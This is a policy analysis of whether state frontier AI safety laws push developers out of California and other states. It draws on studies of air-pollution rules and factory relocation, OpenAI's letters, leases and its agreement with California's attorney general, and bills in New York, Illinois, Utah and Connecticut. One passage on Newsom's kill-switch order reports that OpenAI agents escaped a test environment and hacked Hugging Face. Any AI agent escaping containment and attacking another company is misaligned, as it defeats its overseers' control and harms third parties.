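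He estimated that between 1972 and 1987 the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries, relative to other counties. Carbon monoxide rules account for about 119,100 of those jobs. Strict status lowered employment growth at plants emitting carbon monoxide by about 16.3% over five years. Such plants in strict counties had 201,108 jobs in the first five-year period, 302,989 in the second and 226,294 in the third, and the loss is 16.3% of the sum. Ozone rules account for another 423,400, largely because the industries that emit ozone-forming chemicals employed so many people. The sulfur dioxide rules had almost no effect.

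The total job loss is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 118,400 to 1,065,200. Greenstone also estimated losses of $37 billion in capital and $75 billion in output, but the confidence intervals for both include zero.

The total also depends on how he set up the model. His preferred version gives each plant its own normal rate of growth. Without that adjustment, the carbon monoxide effect drops from 16.3% to 8.6%, and the ozone effect is 1.1%, too small to distinguish from zero. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Greenstone (1998) put the loss at about 100,000 jobs. The evidence that strict rules slowed polluting plants is good, especially for carbon monoxide, but the 590,000 figure is best quoted with the range.

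### A relative loss and a national loss

Suppose a strict county and a lax county each have 1,000 factory jobs, and a company moves 100 of them from the strict one to the lax one. The strict county now has 900 and the lax one 1,100. Comparing the two gives a relative loss of 200 jobs, although the strict county lost only 100 and the country as a whole lost none. If all the lost activity had moved to lax counties, Greenstone's estimate would have been twice the strict counties' true losses.

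Greenstone doubts that all the lost production moved to clean counties. Steel and paper companies have expensive plants that they can't move, and a company that relocated to a clean county might face strict rules there a few years later. Some production may have gone abroad, which his data can't show. Even if the job-loss estimate is taken at face value, it equals about 3.4% of manufacturing employment. Greenstone expects that most of the workers eventually found other jobs, though he cites research showing that displaced workers often take large pay cuts.

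The national figure won't reassure a governor much, because a job that moves from California to Texas is a loss to California whatever the effect on the country. The county studies don't measure that loss either, because a chemical company could often escape the strict rules by building in the next county, without leaving the state.

The air rules also stayed in force despite the losses. A company had little to gain by threatening county officials, who couldn't repeal a federal limit. The same threat is more useful against a state legislature, which can repeal its own AI law.

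### Where new plants open

Regulation should affect the location of new plants more than that of existing ones, because a company opening a new plant has no old building to abandon. Becker and Henderson (2000), in *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries*, estimate that strict regulatory status reduced openings in polluting industries by 26% to 45%. They used plant records from 1963 to 1992 for four industries: industrial chemicals, plastic products, metal containers and wood furniture. In an earlier working paper, they estimated a reduction of 40% to 50%.

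The rules changed which companies built plants as well as where. Regulators were hardest on big plants, so production shifted toward smaller, single-plant companies, which faced less oversight. Large plants that predated the rules benefited from exemptions. Becker and Henderson conclude that both the exemptions and the small new plants made pollution worse. The rules still affected existing plants, however. When Greenstone restricted his data to plants that stayed open throughout each five-year period, he found much the same slowdown as in the full data.

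Millimet summarizes work by John List and colleagues on New York State from 1980 to 1990. A county that failed the ozone standard gained about one fewer new polluting plant a year than it otherwise would have, when the average county gained only 0.4. It also gained about 0.5 fewer relocating plants a year, against an average of 0.2. The effect could exceed the average because the counties with stricter rules might otherwise have attracted more plants than most, but the numbers are too small to give more than a rough idea of its size. The effect on new plants came entirely from American companies, as foreign ones didn't respond to the difference in rules.

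Other studies in Millimet's survey compare whole states. One predicted that a large increase in California's strictness in 1984 (one standard deviation) would have cut employment in foreign-owned chemical plants there by 6%, or 2,500 jobs. Another found that strict states attracted less foreign investment in chemicals but no less in manufacturing as a whole. A third found no overall effect on the size of state economies. Millimet's explanation is that pollution control is a small part of total costs in most industries, so companies choose where to go based on other considerations.

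The regional air agency in Los Angeles imposed unusually strict rules to meet the federal standards. The Economic Policy Institute's *Clearing the Air* examined employment at manufacturing plants that had to cut emissions under those rules. Greenstone cites later research on the region by Eli Berman and Linda Bui as suggesting that environmental rules need not harm companies or their workers. Local rules stricter than the national ones therefore don't always reduce employment.

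### Whether states loosen rules to match their rivals

States may weaken their rules because they expect companies to move, even if few do. The race-to-the-bottom theory predicts that a state with stricter rules than its competitors will loosen them, while a state with laxer rules will have no reason to tighten them.

Konisky (2007) reports in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* that Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet found nearly the opposite in 2002. They measured strictness by what manufacturers spent on controlling pollution. States responded to changes in stricter states but not in laxer ones. They responded to neighbors within about two years and to more distant states within about five.

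Studies of enforcement have produced different results. Woods's *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (2006) found the predicted race to the bottom in how states enforced surface-mining rules. Konisky's *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) examined how states enforced federal air, water and hazardous-waste laws from 1985 to 2000 and found that they responded about as much to strict competitors as to lax ones. More recently, Konisky and Woods's *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* analyzed 35 years of mining and air-pollution enforcement and found that, in both, states responded more to lax competitors than to strict ones. For mining, this pattern was stronger under Republican presidents.

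| Study | Measure of strictness | Response to laxer rivals | Response to stricter rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fredriksson and Millimet | Spending on pollution control | No | Yes |
| Woods | Mining enforcement | Yes | No |
| Konisky | Air, water and waste enforcement | Yes | Yes |
| Konisky and Woods | Mining and air enforcement | Yes | Weaker or none |

The newest study deserves the most weight on enforcement, since it covers the longest period and one of its two researchers had earlier reached a different conclusion. Enforcement is also where states can most easily compete quietly for firms, because a state can inspect fewer mines without repealing anything or holding a public vote. Similarly, an attorney general worried about losing an AI developer could bring no cases under a frontier AI law.

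Some state legislatures have passed laws that stop environmental agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that competition for business helped spread these laws, both among neighboring states and among more distant states with similar economies. If a state passed such a law for AI, its agencies could not set standards stricter than the federal minimum.

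Studies of a single policy may miss some of the competition between states. Fredriksson, List and Millimet used state data from 1977 to 1994 in *Chasing the Smokestack* to test whether states compete with several policies at once. They found that when one state changed a policy, another could respond by changing a different one. For example, a state might answer a rival's looser pollution rules with a tax cut, and a researcher who looked only at pollution rules would see no reaction.

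The same data offer little support for a California effect. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, found that other states barely followed California's changes in spending on pollution control, and that its immediate neighbors didn't seem to follow them at all. But most of that spending takes place inside factories. A Nevada factory can sell paint in California without installing the smokestack filters California requires of its own factories, so Bradford's theory gives no reason to expect the filters to spread. The result is much weaker evidence about standards for products, or about AI laws that bind any developer selling in the state.

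California should be less vulnerable to relocation threats than most states. Konisky argues that a large economy can absorb the loss of a company more easily, and that a small state gains more from each new employer. His data only modestly supported this, and some of the clearest reactions came from states that should have felt the least pressure. The three states with frontier AI laws all have large economies, but this protects them from relocation threats only to a degree.

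### How often an incentive changes a company's choice

States also try to attract companies with tax breaks and grants, and many studies have examined whether these incentives work. Bartik (2018), in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies and concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive it. The Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?* reports that at least 75% of the time, the company would have made the same choice without the incentive.

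Incentives are expensive when most of the companies that receive them would have come anyway. Suppose a state gives $1 million each to 100 companies. If 25 of them came because of the money, the state spent $4 million for each company it attracted, or $50 million each if only two did.

Similarly, a state that weakens a safety law to keep companies loses the law's protections at every company it covers, including those that would have stayed anyway. The percentages for tax breaks don't apply exactly, because a tax break is worth a known amount of cash and a relaxed reporting duty may be worth very little. If the duty costs little to meet, removing it should change even fewer location decisions than a typical tax break does.

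Business surveys often suggest that many more companies are about to relocate, but Konisky notes that a company's threat to leave may be "just cheap talk". He expects regulators to consider the company's investment in fixed plant, the natural resources and transport it needs, and whether it could find workers elsewhere.

Records of actual moves are more reassuring for California. Researchers at the Public Policy Institute of California tracked individual businesses through the 1990s and early 2000s and found that companies moving into or out of the state explained very little of the change in the number of jobs there. Far more of the change came from businesses opening, closing, growing and shrinking. But the data predate the frontier AI companies, and a count of moves misses new hiring that companies shift to other states.

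### Why technology companies stay close together

AI developers have more reason than furniture makers to stay where they are, because their researchers may do better work near other researchers. In a 2021 study of American patents, the economist Enrico Moretti found that inventors produced more and better patents after moving to a city with many others in their field. He also found that inventors at other companies in Rochester, New York, became less productive after Kodak's decline shrank the local technology industry.

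A developer that left the Bay Area alone would give up some of this advantage. It would also have to persuade its staff to move, and those who refused could find work at one of several competing AI companies nearby. The advantage could move if the whole industry left together, but no company can arrange that alone. Moretti's results may not fit AI exactly. The patents he studied cover many technologies, and AI companies keep much of their best work secret, so patents are a poor measure of what their researchers produce.

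Educated workers move more than others. From 2001 to 2010, about 2.1% of American college graduates moved to another state each year, compared with 1.2% of people who had only finished high school, according to figures that Millimet quotes from Raven Molloy and colleagues. Renters moved more often than homeowners, at 3.5% a year compared with 0.9%. Another study in his survey found that skilled workers tend to move to places that pay the most for skill. AI researchers would probably move to Texas if enough companies offered them jobs there, but few would move just because California had passed a reporting law.

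### From factories to AI developers

The air rules in these studies depended on location, so a company that built in a cleaner county escaped the strict version. The results are therefore most useful for predicting what would happen if California restricted training inside its borders. They give no reason to expect companies to leave over a rule tied to sales.

The factory estimates probably understate the effect of a ban on large training runs. Chemical companies under strict air rules could install better equipment and stay, yet openings still fell by at least a quarter. A ban would leave developers no such option. Training is also easier to move than steelmaking, because staff can run it over a network from hundreds of miles away and the product doesn't have to be trucked to customers. Developers already do much of their training outside California, and some of the largest sites are in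 Texas and Tennessee. That makes a ban easier to evade, but it also leaves California with fewer data-center jobs to lose.

The cost of complying matters too. The clearest effects in the factory studies are in heavily polluting industries, where controls are expensive. If an AI developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue spent $10 million a year on safety reports and audits, that would be 0.2% of its revenue. I expect a rule with that cost to have little influence on where the company puts its researchers.

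Becker and Henderson's finding about small plants suggests that exempting small companies carries a risk. The frontier laws, like the air rules, are strictest on the largest companies. A furniture company could respond to the air rules by staying small. Staying small is harder in frontier AI because training a model costs so much, but a well-funded startup with few customers could train a dangerous model and still fall below the laws' revenue threshold.

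These figures are all averages across many plants or companies. If strict rules stop a quarter of new chemical plants, an official can expect to lose about 25 out of 100. California has only a handful of frontier developers, so one founder who moves a company out of anger could make the average useless as a forecast. Losing a single large developer might also hurt the state more than losing several factories.

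Moving a factory can reduce the harm it does. Becker and Henderson's working paper found that polluting activity shifted to cleaner, less populated areas, where fewer people would breathe the smoke. Moving an AI training run to rural Texas has no such benefit, because the finished model could help someone attack Los Angeles wherever it was trained.

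## What AI developers have threatened and what they have done

There are too few frontier developers for statistical analysis, but their letters, agreements and leases are informative. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill would drive people out of the state. In 2025 its executives reportedly discussed moving the company out of California because of a dispute over charity law rather than AI safety. OpenAI stayed, and within three months of SB 53 taking effect it had leased far more office space in the state. Developers can put data centers in other states much more easily than they can move their offices.

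### OpenAI's letter against SB 1047

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to limit any serious risks they found in testing, be able to shut a model down completely, and undergo an outside audit every year (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener to oppose the bill on August 21, 2024, ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing it.

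In the letter from OpenAI (2024), Kwon predicted that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", but he did not say that OpenAI would leave. He also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who thought companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". Kwon agreed with her but did not name any company that planned to do either.

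Brice wrote that OpenAI had claimed companies would leave California, so a legislator who read only the news would have thought OpenAI had made a stronger threat than it did. OpenAI also risked nothing by making its actual threat, since nobody could accuse the company of bluffing if it stayed.

Lofgren offered some evidence in her letter to Wiener, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She pointed out that Meta had just decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of the rules there. That is an example of a company withholding products, not of one moving an office or its legal home. Incorporating elsewhere would have changed little, because OpenAI's nonprofit parent was already a Delaware corporation.

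She was especially worried about open models, whose weights anyone can download. She argued that the bill would make the original developer liable when someone else misused such a model, and that developers would therefore stop releasing them. This objection is more serious than the one about incorporation, because a company can't realistically put weights online for everyone except Californians. A rule that deterred it from releasing them in California would probably deter it from releasing them anywhere.

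### How well Wiener's reply holds up

According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Wiener replied that leaving would make no sense because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. He also complained that Kwon had not criticized "a single provision of the bill". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had objected to an earlier draft, but he also dismissed talk of moving headquarters as theater and negotiating leverage.

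This is a good answer to a threat to move headquarters, but a weaker one to Lofgren's warning about withdrawal. A Texas company that stopped serving Californians would escape the bill, and Wiener could only reply that it would lose the revenue. A San Francisco company would lose more, because if the test was doing business in the state, it would have to give up its offices as well as its customers. But Californians would also lose a product that people in other states could still use.

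Kwon's prediction about engineers is harder to answer, because people might leave even if moving didn't free them from any legal duty. A founder might decide that California had become hostile to AI, or find that investors preferred companies in other states. But the bill itself gave founders little reason to go. A start-up that spent $5 million on training would have been far below the $100 million threshold. If it later crossed the threshold, the bill would have covered it even after a move from San Francisco to Austin, as long as it sold to Californians.

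Kwon did not estimate how many people would leave, and nobody could test the prediction because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Brice reports that Anthropic, another San Francisco developer, told Newsom the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms.

### A milder warning about SB 53

OpenAI was more careful when SB 53 was before the legislature. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) told Newsom that badly designed rules could leave California "lagging behind other states or even countries", but it did not say that it would leave the state. It compared such rules to California's 1970 environmental review law, which made housing much harder to build.

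OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had already done both. Fortune (2025) reported that Nathan Calvin, whose three-person nonprofit worked on SB 53, argued that this exemption could have freed OpenAI from the law's main requirements. Under the final law, a federal standard can replace only the state's incident reporting.

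In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was then still a draft. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. By August 2025 OpenAI had signed the EU code that accompanies the act. California's legislators had good reason to ask why OpenAI had changed its position, although one reversal doesn't prove that every later warning was empty.

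### The reported plan to leave California

The more serious threat came from OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a for-profit arm to raise money. It then wanted to reorganize so that investors could hold ordinary shares. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities operating in the state. By January 2025 he was asking how OpenAI planned to move assets out of its nonprofit, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was also reviewing the plan.

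OpenAI made its largest known concession that May. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told employees that the nonprofit would stay in control, and the company decided this after talks with both attorneys general. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and labor unions still wanted Bonta to stop the reorganization. About $19 billion of investment depended on the reorganization, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*.

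In September Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI's board that its reorganization plan was "subject to review" and raised concerns about how chatbots talk to children. *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) describes the letter. The same month the Wall Street Journal, relying on unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California. SFist (2025) described the idea as a "last-ditch" way to save the reorganization.

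OpenAI said it was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). This statement and the Wall Street Journal's report can both be true, because executives can discuss a move without planning one.

Altman and other executives met Bonta that month to discuss child safety, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Altman spoke to Bonta again in mid-October and said OpenAI would neither leave the state nor sue it if Bonta blocked the reorganization, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of a later Wall Street Journal article. Bonta had been ready to sue. San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie also called him to stress that OpenAI was still in the city. OpenAI and Bonta's office signed an agreement on October 27, and Bonta did not sue.

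### What OpenAI promised

In the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) published, OpenAI promises that its nonprofit and its new for-profit company will both have their headquarters in California. But the promise is subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' legal duties. If the directors concluded that those duties required a move to Texas, OpenAI could argue that the agreement allowed it.

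The duty to give notice is firmer. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in writing at least 21 days before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state. The notice doesn't count as filed until it includes all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the nonprofit's expense. The agreement doesn't let him veto the move, but the three weeks would give the state time to negotiate or prepare a lawsuit.

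The notice duty also covers only the headquarters, so OpenAI could shift its hiring to Texas without giving notice. The agreement's introduction states that the company will keep hiring and adding offices in California, but it sets no numbers or deadline.

Several other terms deal with safety. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair can't sit on the for-profit company's board. When that company's board decides a safety question, it must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. These terms go further than SB 53, which gives nobody the power to stop a release. But they bind only OpenAI, and the committee had already held its powers since September 2024.

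### What the threat may have bought

Moving would not clearly have solved OpenAI's legal problem. According to the agreement, the attorney general also supervises out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit was already one of these, so moving the head office to Texas would not by itself have ended Bonta's authority. Jennings would also have kept hers, because OpenAI would still have been a Delaware corporation. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists conditions she set separately.

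The threat could still have worked politically. The agreement credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to California's economy. Asianet Newsable reports that the company spent months presenting itself as the heart of that economy, a subtle hint at what the state might lose. If the attorney general had sued and OpenAI had left, he would have had to explain the lost jobs, however strong his legal case.

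OpenAI may also have given up very little by promising to keep its headquarters where they were, and nothing if it had no plans to leave. But once people believed it might go, it could offer to stay in return for Bonta's approval.

The settlement has other plausible explanations. OpenAI had conceded on nonprofit control four months before the reported talk of leaving. It also accepted detailed terms on safety and board independence, and Bonta might have lost in court. According to India West, Altman says he told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave. If Bonta believed him, the threat had little force by the end, although it could have influenced the earlier months of bargaining. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether Bonta would have sued if OpenAI had been unable to leave.

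CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought the settlement had many gaps. A coalition later asked Bonta to act on evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts from him, according to the Economic Security Project. His approval depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, so he would have some basis for reopening the matter if the coalition is right.

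### OpenAI's offices since SB 53 took effect

OpenAI has leased an office complex in Mountain View, south of San Francisco. The lease appeared in county property records on February 25, 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, the Mountain View Voice (2026) reported. The complex has five buildings and about 450,000 square feet. OpenAI also subleased 280,000 square feet in San Francisco's Mission Bay, according to CRE Daily's *OpenAI Secures 450K SF in Mountain View, Extending Bay Area Footprint*. The Mission Bay space is about half a mile from OpenAI's existing offices, The Real Deal (2026) reported in March.

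OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to two unnamed people cited by the Financial Times (Fortune, 2026). At 200 square feet per person, a rough planning figure, the two new sites would hold about 3,650 people, slightly more than the planned increase of 3,500. Some of the new staff will work elsewhere, but OpenAI was not preparing to move out of California.

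These leases show that OpenAI could tolerate SB 53, but the law was fairly easy to accept because, according to Senator Wiener's office, it codified the companies' voluntary commitments. OpenAI had also just told Bonta that it would expand in California, and it may have wanted to be seen doing so. It might have signed the same leases without SB 53, or signed fewer under a harsher law.

### Other developers, and moves made for other reasons

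OpenAI's main rivals have also made large commitments to the Bay Area. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. Google and Meta have their headquarters in Silicon Valley. In August 2025 Meta set up a California political committee to support candidates who favor lighter AI regulation, which makes more sense for a company that expects to stay in the state.

Elon Musk has the best record among AI company owners of carrying out threats to relocate. He threatened to take Tesla's headquarters out of California in 2020 over a pandemic closure order, and moved it to Texas the following year. In July 2024 he said that SpaceX and the social network X would go to Texas too. He said the last straw was a new California law that stopped schools from requiring staff to tell parents about a child's gender identity. Six weeks later he publicly supported SB 1047, the strictest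 AI safety bill in the state.

Musk's AI company, xAI, incorporated in Nevada, put its main offices in the Bay Area and built its first large computing center in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk founded it in 2023, after moving Tesla's headquarters out of California, so his dislike of the state's government didn't stop him from looking for AI researchers there. Tesla also kept its California factory and opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto that year.

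Departures caused by taxes can be mistaken for a response to safety rules. A health workers' union proposed a ballot measure for a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of billionaires who lived in California on January 1, 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, moved some of their personal companies out of the state shortly before that date.

The tax is a much likelier motive for moving than SB 53 because the amounts are so much larger. Someone with $200 billion would owe $10 billion under the proposal, while SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation. A billionaire could also avoid the tax by living in Florida on the relevant day, even if his company did not move, but this would not change the company's duties under SB 53.

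### Keeping a product out of one state

Withdrawing a product is a more realistic threat than moving headquarters, because companies have done it on a small scale. Illinois has a strict law on biometric data, such as face scans, and lets people sue over violations. In 2018 Google didn't offer Illinois users a feature that matched selfies with faces in paintings. Sony doesn't sell its robot dog there because it recognizes faces. In 2022 Meta switched off some face filters in Illinois and in Texas, which has a similar law.

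These companies gave up minor features to avoid potentially enormous damages. Illinois's law allows damages of at least $1,000 per person affected. If a feature illegally affected a million residents, the company could owe $1 billion, a thousand times SB 53's largest fine for one violation. Withdrawing a face filter from one state also costs a company almost nothing, whereas a frontier developer would have to withdraw its main product.

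Meta's withdrawal from Europe, which Lofgren cited, was also only partial. Meta held back models that could process images as well as text, but still released text-only models there. Its main difficulty was European data protection law, so the episode is weak evidence about how companies would respond to a duty to publish a safety framework. It does suggest that companies are more likely to withdraw partially than completely. A developer that disliked a state's rule might delay one risky feature there and keep selling everything else.

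### Data centers go elsewhere more easily

A data center doesn't need to be near the company's researchers. OpenAI signed a lease for a data center in Ohio in August 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Data-Center Chief Has Reportedly Left*. Business Today's *OpenAI loses another executive* puts the data center's capacity at 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. OpenAI had leased the two Bay Area office sites only months earlier.

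Ohio has no frontier safety law, but that probably didn't affect OpenAI's choice of the state, since training there doesn't free the company from SB 53. Safety laws don't seem to have determined Anthropic's choices either. Two months after endorsing SB 53, it announced $50 billion of data centers, starting in Texas and New York, where the legislature had already passed a frontier safety bill. Companies choose these sites largely for power, land and speed of construction.

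OpenAI's decisions in Britain show that a company can pause data center investment in a country while planning to add staff there. In 2026 it paused a British data center project, which was to start with 8,000 chips, because of concerns about regulation and energy costs. A week later it announced a permanent London office for more than 500 people, up from the roughly 200 it employed in the city, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push*.

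Rules tied to location can push data centers away even when offices stay. In the clearest example, Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because of their demand for land and power. Developers built many data centers across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, where they could still serve customers in Singapore. Cheaper land and other advantages also attracted developers, so not all of Johor's growth was due to the pause.

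Companies can sometimes escape a local rule without changing sites. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the land for a large data center whose developer wanted city water. The developer went ahead on the same site, which lay outside the city limits, but responded to the refusal by switching to a cooling system that needed much less water.

In early 2026, legislators in New York and several other states proposed pauses on new data centers, mostly because of electricity prices, water use and noise. If New York adopted a pause and a developer built in Ohio instead, residents near the original site would still get what they wanted, but a pause meant to prevent the training of dangerous models would fail because the developer could train them in Ohio.

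## Which state AI safety bills were kept, weakened or stopped

OpenAI stayed in California after SB 53 took effect, but warnings that companies might leave could have weakened the law before it passed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after opponents warned that companies might leave, though he gave other reasons. In other states, AI bills changed or failed mainly because of White House pressure, lawsuits, or disputes about what the bills required. No state has repealed a frontier safety law. Only California's is in effect so far, and there is no public record of a fine under it.

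### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

The California Assembly passed SB 1047 by a wide margin on August 28, 2024, and the state Chamber of Commerce was among the groups that urged Newsom to veto it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Opponents argued that the bill would hold back AI development and force companies out of the state.

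In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill. He said it could make the public feel safe while a smaller, specialized model caused harm, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He objected that it ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He also thought the rules should be based on better evidence about what AI systems could do.

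Newsom pointed out in his message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He did not mention companies leaving. A governor who feared departures would have a good reason not to say so, because admitting it would encourage more threats. He could also have thought that the bill would slow down companies that stayed. The same expensive duties would cause both problems, so we can't tell from his message which one worried him more.

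Even while vetoing the bill, he wrote that a California-only approach to regulation "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, thought Governor Newsom's criticisms contradicted each other. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained that Newsom's office had not raised them while legislators could still amend the bill. Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, blamed the influence of wealthy technology companies. Both had just lost a long fight, and neither offered evidence of what had persuaded Newsom.

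Newsom asked a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li to work on new safeguards. Fortune (2024) reported that Li, whose AI start-up had raised $230 million, had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047. Her published objection was that the bill would harm innovation across the United States, not that companies would move from California to Texas. Newsom's choice of Li suggests that he took the industry's arguments about innovation seriously.

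### What SB 53 left out

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law firm O'Melveny writes in *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) that the law reflects the findings of the report Newsom had asked for. The report did not endorse a particular bill, but according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, it recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, which SB 53 turned into duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

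Two of Newsom's three objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53, which covers only the largest models and does not distinguish between a model that helps run a hospital and one that helps a student write an essay. Only his objection about evidence had an obvious answer, the new report.

The two bills differ much more in the liability a developer could face. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general hold companies liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. SB 53 dropped both provisions, along with SB 1047's shutdown and audit requirements.

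The changes therefore address the developers' complaints better than they address Newsom's published reasons for the veto. Fear of relocation could explain that, since a law that costs less to comply with gives companies less reason to leave. But Newsom might have come to think that the liability rules were bad policy wherever the companies were based, or Wiener might have removed the most disputed provisions just to avoid a second veto. The texts alone are consistent with all three explanations.

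Newsom later returned to an idea in SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a way to shut down their models. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the start of October, two years after vetoing the bill, Newsom had signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

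CBS News also reported that Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards. It did not name them, but they were probably SB 813 and AB 1405. In its 2025 version, SB 813 would have let private bodies certify that AI developers met safety standards, and given certified developers a defense against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Developers had more to gain from bills like these than from SB 1047 because certification could protect them in court.

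### New York weakens its bill and Illinois adds audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. That version barred large developers from deploying models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The final text, which became law in March 2026, replaced most of the original with language modeled on California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on deploying dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The act is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways, such as its shorter deadline for incident reports.

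Hochul presented the law as building on California's framework to create a common standard for the leading technology states. That motive is plausible and matches what companies had asked for, since they could then use one set of documents to comply in both states. President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws eight days before she signed the law, which may have made a moderate law more attractive. Threats to relocate are a weaker explanation, because a developer that moved its offices would still have had to follow the original bill if it served New Yorkers.

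California's standard spread, as the California effect predicts, but in this case it replaced a stricter one. Once a large state has passed a modest law, companies can argue that other states should adopt the same terms for consistency.

By contrast, Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, uses much of the same wording but requires a yearly independent audit, one of the ideas California had dropped with SB 1047. Illinois had less to fear from threats to relocate because no leading frontier developer has its headquarters there. Trump's order, issued almost seven months earlier, did not stop Pritzker from signing. The audits do not start until January 2028, which may have been a concession to the industry or a practical necessity, since few firms yet know how to audit a frontier developer.

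### A White House letter stops a bill in Utah

Utah's HB 286 closely resembled SB 53. It used the same computing and revenue thresholds and would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have required a child protection plan for chatbots with at least a million monthly users if minors might foreseeably use them. Its sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, is a Republican who used to work at Google. A House committee approved the bill without dissent.

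On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Federal pressure is the most likely reason the bill failed. The letter came from a president of the same party as the Senate majority, and he called the bill unfixable, which left Fiefia nothing to negotiate. Other causes are possible, since bills often run out of time in Utah's 45-day regular session and some senators may have disliked this one anyway. Fear of relocation is an unlikely cause because Utah has no leading frontier developer to lose.

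HB 286 could come back. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. The result shows that a Republican in Utah could oppose the White House on AI and still win easily a few months later. It doesn't measure support for the bill, because voters had many other reasons to choose between the two candidates.

Industry opposition had less success in Connecticut. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026. In May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it, as Broadband Breakfast reported.

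The association's argument gave Lamont little reason to veto the bill. A veto would have spared companies one more set of rules, but only Congress could make the other states agree with each other. The argument is more persuasive in Washington than in a state capital, where the governor would be giving up a law that residents may want to slightly reduce a national problem.

### Colorado replaces its law before a judge can rule

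Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a place at school. It required developers and the businesses using those systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but it did not address catastrophic risk.

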